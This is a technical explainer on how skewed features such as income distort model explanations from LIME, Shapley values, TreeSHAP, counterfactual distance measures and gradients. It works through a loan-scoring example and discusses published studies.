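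Distance now counts in standard deviations. If income has a mean μ and the applicant earns x, the weighted points also follow a normal distribution, with its centre at

μ + (x − μ) / (1 + ν²)

The surrogate is therefore fitted between the average and the applicant, and a larger kernel width ν moves it closer to the average. For an applicant at 10.2 and a model with income as its only feature, ν is 0.75 and the fit is centred at an income of about 7.1. With ten features, ν is 2.37 and the centre moves to about 2.9. Adding nine features to the table, even irrelevant ones, thus moves the explanation of a very high earner into the range of ordinary incomes.

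For normally distributed points, the slope of the fitted line equals the model's average slope over those points. This makes it possible to calculate what LIME reports for the lender's score, assuming a table with ten features and a score of 0 for negative incomes:

| Applicant's income | True slope of the score | Surrogate's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 10.2 | 0 | 0.12 |

A small raise would help the first applicant but not the second. Their surrogates are still similar, because both approximate the score over broadly the same set of incomes.

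LIME also fails in a different way for the most extreme earner, whose income is 25. With income as the only feature, the nearest perturbed points are about seven standard deviations away and have weights around 10⁻²⁰. The penalty then outweighs the data, and income gets an attribution of practically zero regardless of the model. With ten features, and average values on the other nine, the remaining 4,999 points have a combined weight of about 0.3, while the person's row has a weight of 1. The surrogate is then close to a straight line from the model's prediction for the person to its predictions for incomes around 5. The penalty also shrinks the attributions of the other nine features to about a fifth of their proper size, so an extreme value on one feature can distort the explanation of all the others.

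### Centring the draws on the applicant

The library can centre the draws on the applicant only when binning is turned off, and even then it uses the training data's standard deviation for the spread. Replying to AdamBacon1257624653 (2018) on the project's discussion page, the library's author explained that he wants to perturb each feature according to its scale. For income, this scale comes largely from the tail. The standard deviation is 2.16, and 78% of people earn less than that.

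Centring the draws on the applicant's own income solves the problem for the applicant at 10.2. The score is flat around her income, so the surrogate's slope falls from 0.12 to 0. For the median applicant, the slope stays at 0.19 because the draws still extend far beyond the range in which the score climbs. Centring also gives the median applicant more impossible incomes, with about 32% of the draws negative, compared with 22% when they are centred on the mean.

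A surrogate fitted in the right place is also better at picking up sample artefacts. In the earlier example of the tree with the accidental step at 10.2 and the applicant who earns 12, the surrogate with centred draws and ten features estimates that her risk rises by about 4 points for each additional median income. This estimate blurs the step but still reflects it. It is therefore more faithful to the model than the binned version's +1 point, but more misleading about the population, in which income has no effect on risk.

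LIME can generate thousands of perturbed points around an applicant even when the model has learned from only a few real people there. With income as the only feature, most of the weight for an applicant at 10.2 falls between 8.9 and 11.5, but only about seven of the 1,000 people in the training sample are in that interval.

### One width for the whole range

LIME uses the same width, measured in standard deviations, for every applicant, so the width covers far more people in the dense part of the distribution than in the tail. The following table shows how many of 1,000 people have an income within one default width of the applicant's.

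| Applicant's income | Model with 1 feature | Model with 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 832 | 965 |
| 10.2 | 9 | 48 |
| 25 | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

The median applicant's neighbourhood contains nearly everyone, so her explanation comes close to describing the whole model. The highest earners have almost nobody in their neighbourhoods.

Reducing the width improves the first applicant's explanation but worsens the others'. The width would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations for the surrogate to recover 90% of the score's true slope at the median, and the same width around 10.2 includes about three people. With ten features, points also have to be close on every feature to get much weight. At a width of 0.3, the combined weight of the 4,999 points around an average applicant would be only about 0.01 to 0.02, so the penalty would shrink all ten attributions almost to zero.

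Kopper measured the effect of the width in simulations where he knew the right answer. In one, a feature raised the outcome with a slope of 5 up to a certain value and had no effect beyond it, much like the lender's score. LIME recovered the correct slope at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below 0.1 the slopes varied wildly between runs, and above 0.7 they approached the average over the whole range. In real data on daily bicycle rentals, for several of the days he examined, he found no width that gave an explanation both stable and local.

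The features in Kopper's simulations were normally distributed, so the trade-off between stability and locality exists without skew. With skew, according to the calculation above, no single width may be acceptable for both a person in the dense part and a person in the tail, though Kopper did not test this.

Gruber used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions of Boston house prices for two cases, one average and one with the highest observed value of every feature. He repeated each explanation 100 times with different random draws, and the attributions varied more for the extreme case. He thinks the most likely reason is that fewer perturbed points fall near it, although the model could also be rougher there. He used another option of the R version, which draws from each feature's estimated density, so the perturbed points followed the shape of the data. The comparison doesn't isolate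 the effect of skew, because a case that is extreme on every feature is far from all the others for many reasons.

He also found that binning gave less stable attributions than drawing from a normal distribution or an estimated density, at every number of perturbed points he tried. More points made all the methods more stable, but the errors calculated above persist however many points the library draws.

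### Sampling at the decision boundary

Perturbed points near an applicant are of little use for explaining a decision if the model's output is flat around her. For example, the lender approves everyone near an applicant with an income of 10. Sokol and colleagues point out that a meaningful surrogate needs points that the model assigns to different classes, or at least gives clearly different probabilities.

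Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose sampling near the decision boundary instead, where the model switches between approval and refusal. Their method searches in growing spheres around the applicant until it finds a point that the model classifies differently. It then draws points uniformly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate to them without distance weights. The surrogate therefore describes the part of the boundary nearest the applicant.

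They first illustrated the problem on an artificial dataset with two features, whose points formed two interlocking crescents. A random forest learned a strongly curved boundary, but LIME's surrogates for three points in different places had similar slopes. They then drew new points uniformly in a small ball around each explained case and calculated how well the surrogate separated the two classes predicted by the model there. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

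| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the four real datasets, moving the sample improved the scores far more than narrowing the kernel, even though Laugel and colleagues had tuned the narrower width for each dataset. This agrees with the calculations for the income example, where a narrower width could not make up for points in the wrong place. The credit card data include monetary amounts, which usually have long tails, but the experiment did not vary skewness, so it does not show how much of the improvement is related to it.

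Sokol and colleagues object that the comparison was run with LIME's bins switched off, so it did not test the method as designed. The objection is fair, and the result applies only to the unbinned version. The default version, which uses bins, still has problems with its top bin.

Moving the sample to the boundary also changes what the explanation describes. For the applicant at 10, the nearest boundary is at an income of 1, so the surrogate would have a slope of about 0.5. This slope correctly describes what separates approval from refusal, but not how the score changes around her own income. The nearest boundary may also be due to chance in the training data. Suppose the model has learned to refuse everyone above 24 because the person at 25 defaulted. For an applicant who earns 20, the search would find the boundary at 24 before the one at 1, and the explanation would be that a higher income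 counts against her.

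## How Shapley values depend on the reference data

LIME draws its artificial rows from summary statistics, whereas Shapley values use artificial rows that mix the values of two real people. Each row keeps the applicant's values for some features and takes the rest from someone in the reference data, which is usually a random sample of the training rows. An applicant's attributions therefore depend on who is in that sample. When a feature is skewed, a few extreme rows can strongly influence the attributions.

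### The formula

A Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when a feature goes from absent to present. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method needs a rule for what "absent" means. Interventional Shapley values use this one:

v(S) = average over the reference rows r of f(x on S, r elsewhere)

Here x is the applicant's row and S is the set of present features. The model f receives the applicant's values for the features in S and row r's values for the rest. The value v is the average prediction for the reference data when no features are present, and the applicant's prediction when all are present.

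The Shapley value of feature i in a table with d features is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weights by imagining that the features arrive one at a time in a random order. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before feature i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

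φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

In the sum of all the attributions, the intermediate terms cancel, which gives the rule from the first section:

sum of attributions = applicant's prediction − average prediction for the reference data

The Shapley formula works with any reference data, so *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each reference distribution. In a small example adapted from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two features, and both equal 1 for the case being explained. If both are 0 in the reference row, each gets an attribution of ½. If the first feature is 1 in the reference row and the second is 0, the first gets an attribution of 0 and the second gets 1.

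### Mean and median in a linear model

In a linear model, replacing a reference row's income with the applicant's changes the output by β times the difference, whatever the other features are. The Shapley value of income is therefore

φ = β (x − mean income in the reference data)

If the reference data is the whole population in the income example, the mean income is 1.65, and 69% of people earn less than that. If β is positive, all of these people get a negative attribution. The person with the median income gets −0.65β.

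Now suppose the lender uses a single reference row with the median income. The attribution becomes β(x − 1), so the median earner gets 0 and only half of the population get a negative attribution. Everyone's attribution is 0.65β higher than before, and the starting value is lower by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. But the attribution changes from negative to positive for the 19% of people who earn between the median and the mean.

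Both sets of numbers are correct because they use different reference points. The −0.65β is how far the median earner's income puts her below the average score, which a few high earners pull up. The 0 means that her income does not move her score away from a typical earner's. Someone who earns 1.3 times the median earns more than the median but less than the average, so "your income lowered your score" is misleading unless the explanation also states what the income is being compared with.

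Comparing applicants is safer than interpreting one applicant's attribution alone, because in a linear model the difference between two applicants' income attributions is the income coefficient β times the difference between their incomes, regardless of the reference data.

The reference mean also varies from one sample to the next. With 100 random rows, its standard error is about 0.22, or 15% of the distance between the income quartiles, compared with about 7% for a normally distributed feature. An applicant who earns 1.5 times the median gets a negative attribution when the reference data cover the whole population but, because of this variation, a positive one in roughly a quarter of 100-row samples.

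Much of this variation comes from single rows. If the lender draws 100 of its 1,000 training rows, the sample has a 10% chance of including the person who earns 25. Including that row raises the reference mean by about 0.23 and lowers everyone's income attribution by 0.23β.

### A threshold that few people cross

Suppose a model outputs 1 when income exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, and about 5.4% of people have incomes above 5. For anyone below the threshold, the Shapley value of income is the negative of the share of reference rows above it. With the whole population as reference data, this value is −0.054 for people below the threshold and +0.946 for people above it.

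A reference set of 40 random rows contains nobody above the threshold about 11% of the time. All 40 rows then have an output of 0, and so does an applicant who earns less than 5, so there is no difference to explain. Income gets an attribution of exactly 0 for everyone below the threshold, as if the model ignored it. With 100 rows, the chance of this is about 0.4%, but it rises quickly for rarer values:

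| Share of people above the threshold | No such person in 40 rows | In 100 rows | In 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 11% | 0.4% | Practically never |
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 37% |

These chances would be the same for a symmetric feature, but skew widens the range they affect, as it does for the tail leaf of a tree. Incomes above 5 take up 80% of the range from 0 to 25.

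Even when the reference rows include some high earners, the number of high earners varies from sample to sample. With 100 reference rows, the attribution for people below the threshold typically differs from −0.054 by about 0.023, which is more than 40% of its size. For people above the threshold, the same error is only about 2% of the attribution of 0.946.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, report that SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 random rows as the reference set. They tested this advice on a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. For each size of reference set, they drew 100 sets and measured how much the SHAP values varied from set to set.

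If random sampling is the only cause, increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 should reduce the variance by a factor of ten. In the study, it fell by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the variable. Blood measurements that usually have long tails did not stand out. The factor was 15 for creatinine and 7 for lactate, compared with 23 for sodium, which is usually close to symmetric. The study covers one dataset and one network, and it did not examine skew, so it supports using more rows in general but not a special rule for skewed features.

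Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied how features rank by importance, since people often read the ranking. They explained the same predictions repeatedly, each time with a new set of 100 reference rows. For one kind of neural network on the consumer credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. The attributions changed only slightly, but several features had such similar attributions that this was enough to reorder them. The software also makes other random choices that the researchers could not fully control, so the reference rows may not explain all of the differences in ranking.

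### How averages hide the tail

Analysts often average the absolute attributions over many people to find out which features matter most overall. In the threshold example, 5.4% of people have an attribution of +0.946 and the rest have −0.054, so the average absolute attribution is only about 0.10.

If the model also has a yes-or-no feature that raises the output by 0.22 for half of the population, that feature gets +0.11 for people who have it and −0.11 for everyone else, an average magnitude of 0.11. It ranks above income, although it never contributes more than 0.11 to a prediction and income contributes almost 0.95 for 54 people in 1,000. If the income threshold were at the 99th percentile, income's average magnitude would be only 0.02.

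Skew lowers the average in linear models too. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated credit scores from a linear formula with four evenly distributed features. One of them, the length of the credit history, runs from 0 to 50 and has a coefficient of 2.5. Its true importance is 31.25, the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean.

A feature's average distance from its mean depends on the shape of its distribution. It is 0.87 standard deviations for a uniformly distributed feature, 0.80 for a normal one and 0.58 for income in the running example. So if income and a normally distributed feature contribute equally to the variance of the predictions, income's average absolute attribution is 27% lower. Its contributions are small for most people and very large for a few.

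*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans. It compares a bar chart of average absolute attributions with a plot that has one dot for every person. In the second plot, the attributions for many medical tests had long right tails, so a feature with low overall importance could be decisive for particular people. Long-tailed test values may have contributed to these tails, but a model can also produce them from a symmetric feature if it reacts only to extreme values.

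### Rows that mix two people

Interventional Shapley values do not account for dependence between features. Suppose the table also contains credit limits, and that the logarithms of income and credit limit are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. Among people at the 99th percentile of income, 95% have a credit limit within a certain interval, but only about 11% of the whole population do. When the method combines an income of 10.2 with a random person's credit limit, the limit therefore falls outside that interval in about 89% of cases. For an applicant with the median income, it falls outside the corresponding interval in 39% of cases.

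These percentages depend on the applicant's rank and on the correlation, so they would be the same if the model were given the logarithms of the features. Skew does affect how far the model has to extrapolate. An income of 10.2 is 4 standard deviations above the mean on the original scale and 2.3 on the log scale. A neural network may predict almost anything for a high income combined with a low credit limit. A tree returns a leaf's value, but the training rows in that leaf may be very different from the mixed row.

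This affects the attributions of all features. In a random order, income comes before any other given feature half of the time, so half of the weight in that feature's attribution is on rows with the applicant's income. For the person who earns 25, the training data contain one real row with that income.

Extreme values in the reference data also affect the explanations of ordinary applicants. The model from the previous section refuses everyone above 24 because of a single default. If the defaulter is one of 100 reference rows and scores lie between 0 and 1, that row can change an ordinary applicant's attribution by up to 0.01. If the output has no upper limit, as in the linear model, a single row can have a much larger effect.

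Using one fixed row as the reference avoids this randomness, but the row can be unrealistic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) point out in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that fixed replacement values can push predictions systematically towards one class. In their experiments on tabular data, they replaced absent values with the mean.

The mean of a skewed feature is a particularly poor substitute for a typical value. A lender that approves only people who earn more than 1.3 times the median refuses 60% of the population but approves a person with the mean income. The mean can also fall where there are no data. In the first section's example, the feature is zero for half of the customers and around 10 for the other half, so the mean is about 5, a value that practically nobody has.

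Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the model's outputs for altered rows so that the predicted classes match those for the original rows as closely as possible. This adjustment reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables. But the explanation describes the adjusted model, and the altered rows are as unrealistic as before.

Conditional Shapley values fill in absent features only with values that fit the present ones. They also have problems with irregular data, such as incomes that people round or an analyst has capped. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), spikes and cut-offs in a distribution can make v(S) jump.

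### What path-dependent TreeSHAP does instead

For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues developed a fast exact algorithm called TreeSHAP. One version compares the applicant with each reference row, and they used 200 such rows in their experiments. The path-dependent version, which was the default in 2019, needs no reference rows because it uses the number of training rows that reached each node of the tree. To calculate v(S), it starts at the top of the tree and follows two rules:

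1. If a node splits on a present feature, it takes the applicant's branch.
2. If a node splits on an absent feature, it takes both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training rows in each.

In a tree with a single split at an income of 5, the weights are 0.946 and 0.054, which give the same result as interventional Shapley values with all 1,000 training rows as reference data. The node counts include every training row, so they reflect how few people are in the tail, and no random draw can leave the high earners out. The drawback is that the user can't choose a different comparison.

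The two versions can differ considerably when features are related. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if a person's income is above 5 and their credit limit is above 3. Of 1,000 people, 54 have the high income and 100 have the high limit, and 50 have both. A tree can compute this function by splitting on either feature first. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the attributions are:

| Method | Income | Credit limit |
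|---|---|---|
| Interventional, all training rows | 0.498 | 0.452 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on limit first | 0.275 | 0.675 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | 0.911 | 0.039 |

The attributions in each row add up to 0.95, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 0.05. The two trees give identical predictions for everyone, but their path-dependent attributions rank the features in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey list it as desirable for models that compute the same function to get the same attributions, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives these two trees different ones.

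The difference comes from the node counts, which reflect only the splits above each node. Lundberg and colleagues describe the weighted averages as estimates of the expected output given the present features. But if the tree splits on credit limit first and only income is present, the algorithm weights the top split by the share of all people with a high limit, which is 10%. Among people who earn more than 5, the share is 50 out of 54, or 93%.

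In a boosted model with hundreds of trees, each attribution is a sum over trees that may split on features in different orders. An analyst can check whether this matters by also running the interventional version. A large gap between the two sets of attributions shows that they depend on how the method handles related features.

### Choosing the reference data

The choice of reference data can matter a lot even with a single feature, as it does for the lender's score from the first section, which is 0.5 at the median income and 1 at twice the median or more.

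| Reference data | Attribution at the median | Attribution at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No income | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Median income | 0 | +0.50 |
| Mean income | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Whole population | −0.06 | +0.44 |
| Two cluster centres, weighted by size | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| Two cluster centres, equal weights | −0.30 | +0.20 |

In this model, using the mean income as the reference gives different attributions from using the whole population, though the two would match in a linear model. A person with the mean income scores 0.82, while the population's average score is 0.56. High earners pull up the mean income, but they can't pull up the average score as much because the score can't go above 1.

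The meaning of a default reference value of zero depends on how the data were preprocessed. If income is on its original scale, zero represents a person with no income, and everyone's income gets a positive attribution. If income has been standardised, zero represents the mean.

The cluster centres come from k-means, which divides the data into groups to minimise the squared distances from each group's average. Squaring the distances gives extreme values a lot of influence. With two clusters, the centres in the income example are at 1.2 and 7.3, and the upper cluster contains only 7.4% of people. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes the centres as a compact summary of the training data that saves computing time.

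With centres weighted by cluster size, the reference mean is still exactly 1.65, so attributions in a linear model don't change. Without the weights, the upper cluster counts for half the reference data, so the reference mean rises to about 4.25 and the median earner's attribution in the linear model falls from −0.65β to −3.25β. More clusters would approximate the score better, but equal weights would still give the tail too much influence.

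Hwang and colleagues compared weighted cluster centres with random rows as reference data, using 100 of each. On Give Me Some Credit, the centres gave almost the same attributions in every run. This stability was misleading, because those attributions were roughly three to eight times further from the ones based on all the training data than the attributions from random rows were. For a decision tree, the three most important features differed from the full-data result by more than a randomised benchmark in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random rows. Credit data often have long tails, but the comparison doesn't show whether skewed features caused the centres to perform worse.

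Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared a wider range of references, also called baselines, in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They tested six on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods, including two versions of SHAP. They replaced the highest-attribution features with random noise and measured how much the model's accuracy dropped. A larger drop suggested that the model did rely on those features.

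No reference was best everywhere. Random training rows, a constant, and random values centred on the case being explained usually did well. Drawing each value uniformly from the feature's range, or using the row furthest from the case, often did no better than a random baseline.

Haug and colleagues suggest that the uniform and maximum-distance references produce values unlike the real data. The income example supports this, since about 59% of uniform draws between 0 and 25 lie above the 99th percentile, and the person who earns 25 is the row furthest from almost any applicant. However, they did not vary skewness or test the median, and they standardised all continuous features. Their experiment is reasonable evidence against these two references, but it does not settle whether the mean or the median is better for a skewed feature.

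Random rows have the advantage of reflecting the data's distribution, provided the data are still current. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when their distributions match. It also cites earlier work in which a "heavily skewed" reference sample distorted SHAP explanations. Here, "skewed" means unrepresentative, not long-tailed.

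The inflation example in the first section is such a mismatch. If all incomes double and the lender keeps both its linear model and its old reference data, the median earner's attribution rises from −0.65β to +0.35β. With new reference data, it would be −1.30β. Using the old data compares her score with past scores, while using the new data compares it with other people's scores today.

Even a current sample leaves uncertainty about the distribution. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes reporting an interval that covers every value an attribution could take under the plausible distributions. The paper concentrates on distributions with independent features. In the threshold example, a sample of 1,000 people narrows the share who earn more than 5 to between about 4.0% and 6.8%. The attribution is then between −0.068 and −0.040 for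 people below the threshold, and between 0.932 and 0.960 for those above it.

Li proves a more general result about sensitivity to the data distribution, though it concerns a simplified model built from an explanation, not the choice of reference data. Suppose the simplified model's average loss is within ε of the true model's overall, but at least δ higher in some region. If a share λ of the data moves into that region, the simplified model's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε.

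The tail of a skewed feature may well be such a region. If the simplified model is exact for 99% of people and its loss is 0.3 higher for the top 1%, the overall difference is 0.003. Moving 10% of the data into the tail raises that difference to at least 0.027. An explanation can therefore look accurate on data from the original population but be inaccurate when more high earners apply.

A lender can also choose the reference data to suit a particular question. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* describes a way to generate reference rows for which the model's output is close to a chosen value. If that value is the lender's approval threshold of 0.5, the attributions explain the difference between an applicant's score and the threshold.

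*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proposes using one k-means cluster as the comparison group. In the linear model, an applicant at the 99th percentile has an attribution of 8.6β relative to the whole population, but 2.9β relative to the upper of the two income clusters. The smaller number is more informative if she wants to know how she compares with other high earners. It is also less certain, because only about 74 of the 1,000 training rows belong to that cluster. The cluster's mean income typically varies by about 0.5 between samples, compared with 0.07 for the mean of all 1,000 rows.

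## Counterfactual and gradient explanations on a skewed scale

To find the nearest counterfactual, a method has to compare changes in different features, such as a higher income and a better credit rating. Common ways of comparing these changes can give very different results when a feature is skewed. Gradients have a related problem because they measure an effect per unit, so their size depends on the unit chosen.

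### Distance in median absolute deviations

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's row, f is the model and y′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises missing that output, and d penalises moving away from her row. In practice, the search keeps raising λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance is

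d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between people's values and the feature's median.

In the income example, the median absolute deviation is about 0.60, because half of the population earn between 0.40 and 1.60. The standard deviation is 2.16, so the penalty for the same raise is 3.6 times as large when measured in median absolute deviations as in standard deviations. The search depends only on how the penalties for different features compare. Switching to median absolute deviations multiplies the penalty for a normally distributed feature by 1.48, so the penalty for changing income becomes about 2.4 times as large relative to such a feature.

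Wachter and colleagues chose this distance partly because it is less sensitive to outliers than one based on the standard deviation. In a sample of 1,000 people, removing the top earner, whose income is 25, lowers the standard deviation by about 6% and hardly changes the median absolute deviation. Dividing by the feature's range, as the counterfactual system *GeCo* (2021) does, makes the distance much more sensitive to outliers. The second-highest income is typically about 19, so removing the top earner increases the measured distance for every change in income by about a third.

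They also mention that adding up absolute differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to understand. They argue that this measure suits people who want to check their records for mistakes, because it amounts to assuming that errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same spread at every value. A constant spread is doubtful for a skewed feature. An error of 0.6 would more than double an income of 0.5 but would hardly matter at 25, and errors in recorded incomes probably grow with the income.

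By 2019 most work on counterfactuals had adopted this distance, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances among the alternatives. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations, but a few extreme rows can inflate the variances it relies on.

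No such scale measures how hard a change is for a real person. *The Hidden Assumptions* points out that a change can be large on a normalised scale and still be easy for someone to make. A change can also be small on the scale and hard to make. DiCE, an open-source library, divides by the median absolute deviation by default. In its tutorial, *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, the resulting weights imply that changing one's working hours is about three times as hard as changing one's age. The tutorial concedes that this sounds odd and explains that ages vary more in the data.

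### Costs in percentiles

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure changes by how far they move a person within the population:

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(x′ⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

where Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value of feature j is at most v. Moving from an income of 0.8 to 1.2 passes about 16% of people, whereas moving from 10 to 12 passes only 0.4%, although the second raise is five times larger.

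For choosing among several possible changes, Ustun and colleagues propose a different cost, based on the share of people who are still above the applicant. For a single feature, its size is

log [ (1 − Q(x)) / (1 − Q(x′)) ]

Under this cost, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs 0.69, and moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11.

Suppose a lender assesses applicants by their income and credit rating, and the ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100. The lender has refused two applicants, Ana and Beth. Each would be approved after either of two changes.

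| Change | Standard deviations | Median absolute deviations | Percentile points | Log-percentile cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: income 10 to 12 | 0.93 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Ana: rating 600 to 720 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 38 | 1.47 |
| Beth: income 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Beth: rating 720 to 780 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 8 | 1.16 |

When changes are measured in median absolute deviations, the suggested change is a better rating for Ana and a higher income for Beth. Measuring in percentile points swaps these suggestions. With either of the other two measures, the suggested change is a higher income for both.

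Measuring distance in raw units and in percentiles can even lead to opposite recommendations for a single feature. Suppose a model rejects applicants with incomes between 4 and 12, and an applicant earns 6. In raw units, the nearest approved income is just below 4, since that requires a drop of 2 rather than a rise of 6, so the recommendation is to earn less. In percentiles, the drop passes 4.6% of people and the rise only 3.0%, so the recommendation is to earn twice as much.

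When cost is measured in percentiles, a large raise at the top of the income scale can have a very low cost. Ustun and colleagues expect unrealistic demands to be easy to spot because their cost will be high, and give the example of raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. If $50,000 is the median, that change has a cost of about 50 percentile points, but raising an income from $500,000 to $1 million has a cost of less than one point. Beyond the highest income in the sample, further raises have a cost of zero percentile points, and the log-percentile cost requires a division by zero.

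Measuring distance in percentiles also makes explanations more likely to reflect sample artefacts in the tail. In an earlier example, a model refuses everyone who earns more than 24 because one person defaulted. For an approved applicant who earns 20, reaching 24 is a change of 6.7 median absolute deviations but only 0.06 percentile points. Almost any change in another feature would be larger in percentiles, so her explanation would probably be that a higher income would lose her the loan.

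*Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) uses a symmetric version of the log-percentile cost that rises towards both ends of the distribution, on the grounds that changes are harder there. It also checks for outliers by measuring the percentile shift between a counterfactual and a row of the data. This check is weak in the tail. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 earns between 19 and 25, a counterfactual income of 22 is still within 0.1 percentile points of a real person's.

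### When most values are identical

If more than half of a feature's values are the same, its median absolute deviation is 0. Suppose 80% of applicants have no overdue bills and one applicant has 40. A distance that divides each change by this deviation is then infinite for any change in the number of bills, and gives 0/0 if the number stays the same. A yes-or-no feature has the same problem unless the two answers are equally common.

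The median absolute deviation can also jump when the data barely change. In the first section's example, a feature is zero for half of the customers and clusters around 10 for the rest. If 51% of the values are zero, the deviation is 0, but if 49% are, it is about 4.1.

DiCE includes a function that, according to its documentation, returns "a practical value instead" when a feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0, but the documentation doesn't give the value. The tutorial's sample code for custom weights skips this function and calculates 1/MAD directly, so it would divide by zero for such a feature. When users supply only summary information about the data, DiCE 0.7 sets every MAD to 1 by default.

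If a deviation of 0 were also replaced with 1, the effect would depend on the scale. DiCE rescales continuous features to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, clearing two of the overdue bills would add 2/40, or 0.05, to the distance, as much as a raise of 0.03 median incomes. On the original scale, clearing them would add 2, as much as a raise of 1.2 median incomes. The replacement value therefore determines whether the explanation is likely to mention the bills, and the applicant has no way to see that value.

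Percentile costs stay finite, but they depend on how Q treats ties. If 80% of applicants have no overdue bills and 10% have exactly one, clearing that one bill has a cost of 10 percentile points under Ustun and colleagues' definition, which counts everyone at or below a value. The cost would be 80 points if Q counted only people strictly below the value.

### Gradients and units

Writing income as x = eᵘ, where u is log income, gives dx/du = x. By the chain rule,

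∂f/∂(log x) = x × ∂f/∂x

At an income of 10, the gradient with respect to log income is ten times the gradient with respect to income. Suppose a score rises by 0.04 for each additional $40,000 of income (the median income) and by 0.1 for each standard deviation increase in credit rating.

| Unit of income | Gradient at an income of 1 | Gradient at an income of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
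| One median income | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One standard deviation | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| One unit of log income | 0.04 | 0.4 |

For the applicant who earns 10, income ranks above the rating only on the log scale. On that scale, income is also ten times as important for her as for the median earner, while in the other units it is equally important for both. All of these gradients describe the same model correctly. Software usually reports gradients with respect to the network's inputs, so the preprocessing determines the ranking unless the analyst converts the gradients to another unit.

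Some methods multiply each gradient by the input value. For unscaled income, the product equals the gradient with respect to log income. For standardised income, it is (x − mean) × ∂f/∂x, which is negative for anyone below the mean if the score rises with income. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) explains that multiplying by the input implicitly compares it with zero, so the result depends on whether zero stands for no income or the mean income.

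### Integrated gradients

The lender's score from the first section has a gradient of 0 at an income of 10, although income clearly helped that applicant. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline b to the applicant x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula for a straight path:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

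The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), so they depend on the baseline, much as Shapley values depend on the reference data.

On a skewed scale, most of a straight path to an extreme value runs through ranges with hardly any data. If the baseline is the median income and the applicant earns 25, 62% of the path lies above 10.2, where a sample of 1,000 has about ten people. Only 4% lies between the median and the upper quartile, where the same sample has 250. If the network receives log income, 28% of a straight path in log income lies above 10.2 and 21% lies between the median and the upper quartile.

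With one feature, the exact result is f(x) − f(b), however f varies between b and x. But software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. If it divides the range from 1 to 25 into ten equal steps and evaluates the gradient at their midpoints, the first gradient is at an income of 2.2, where the lender's score is already flat. The software would miss the score's rise below an income of 2 and give income an attribution of 0 instead of 0.5. Comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(b) would reveal the error, and more steps would fix it.

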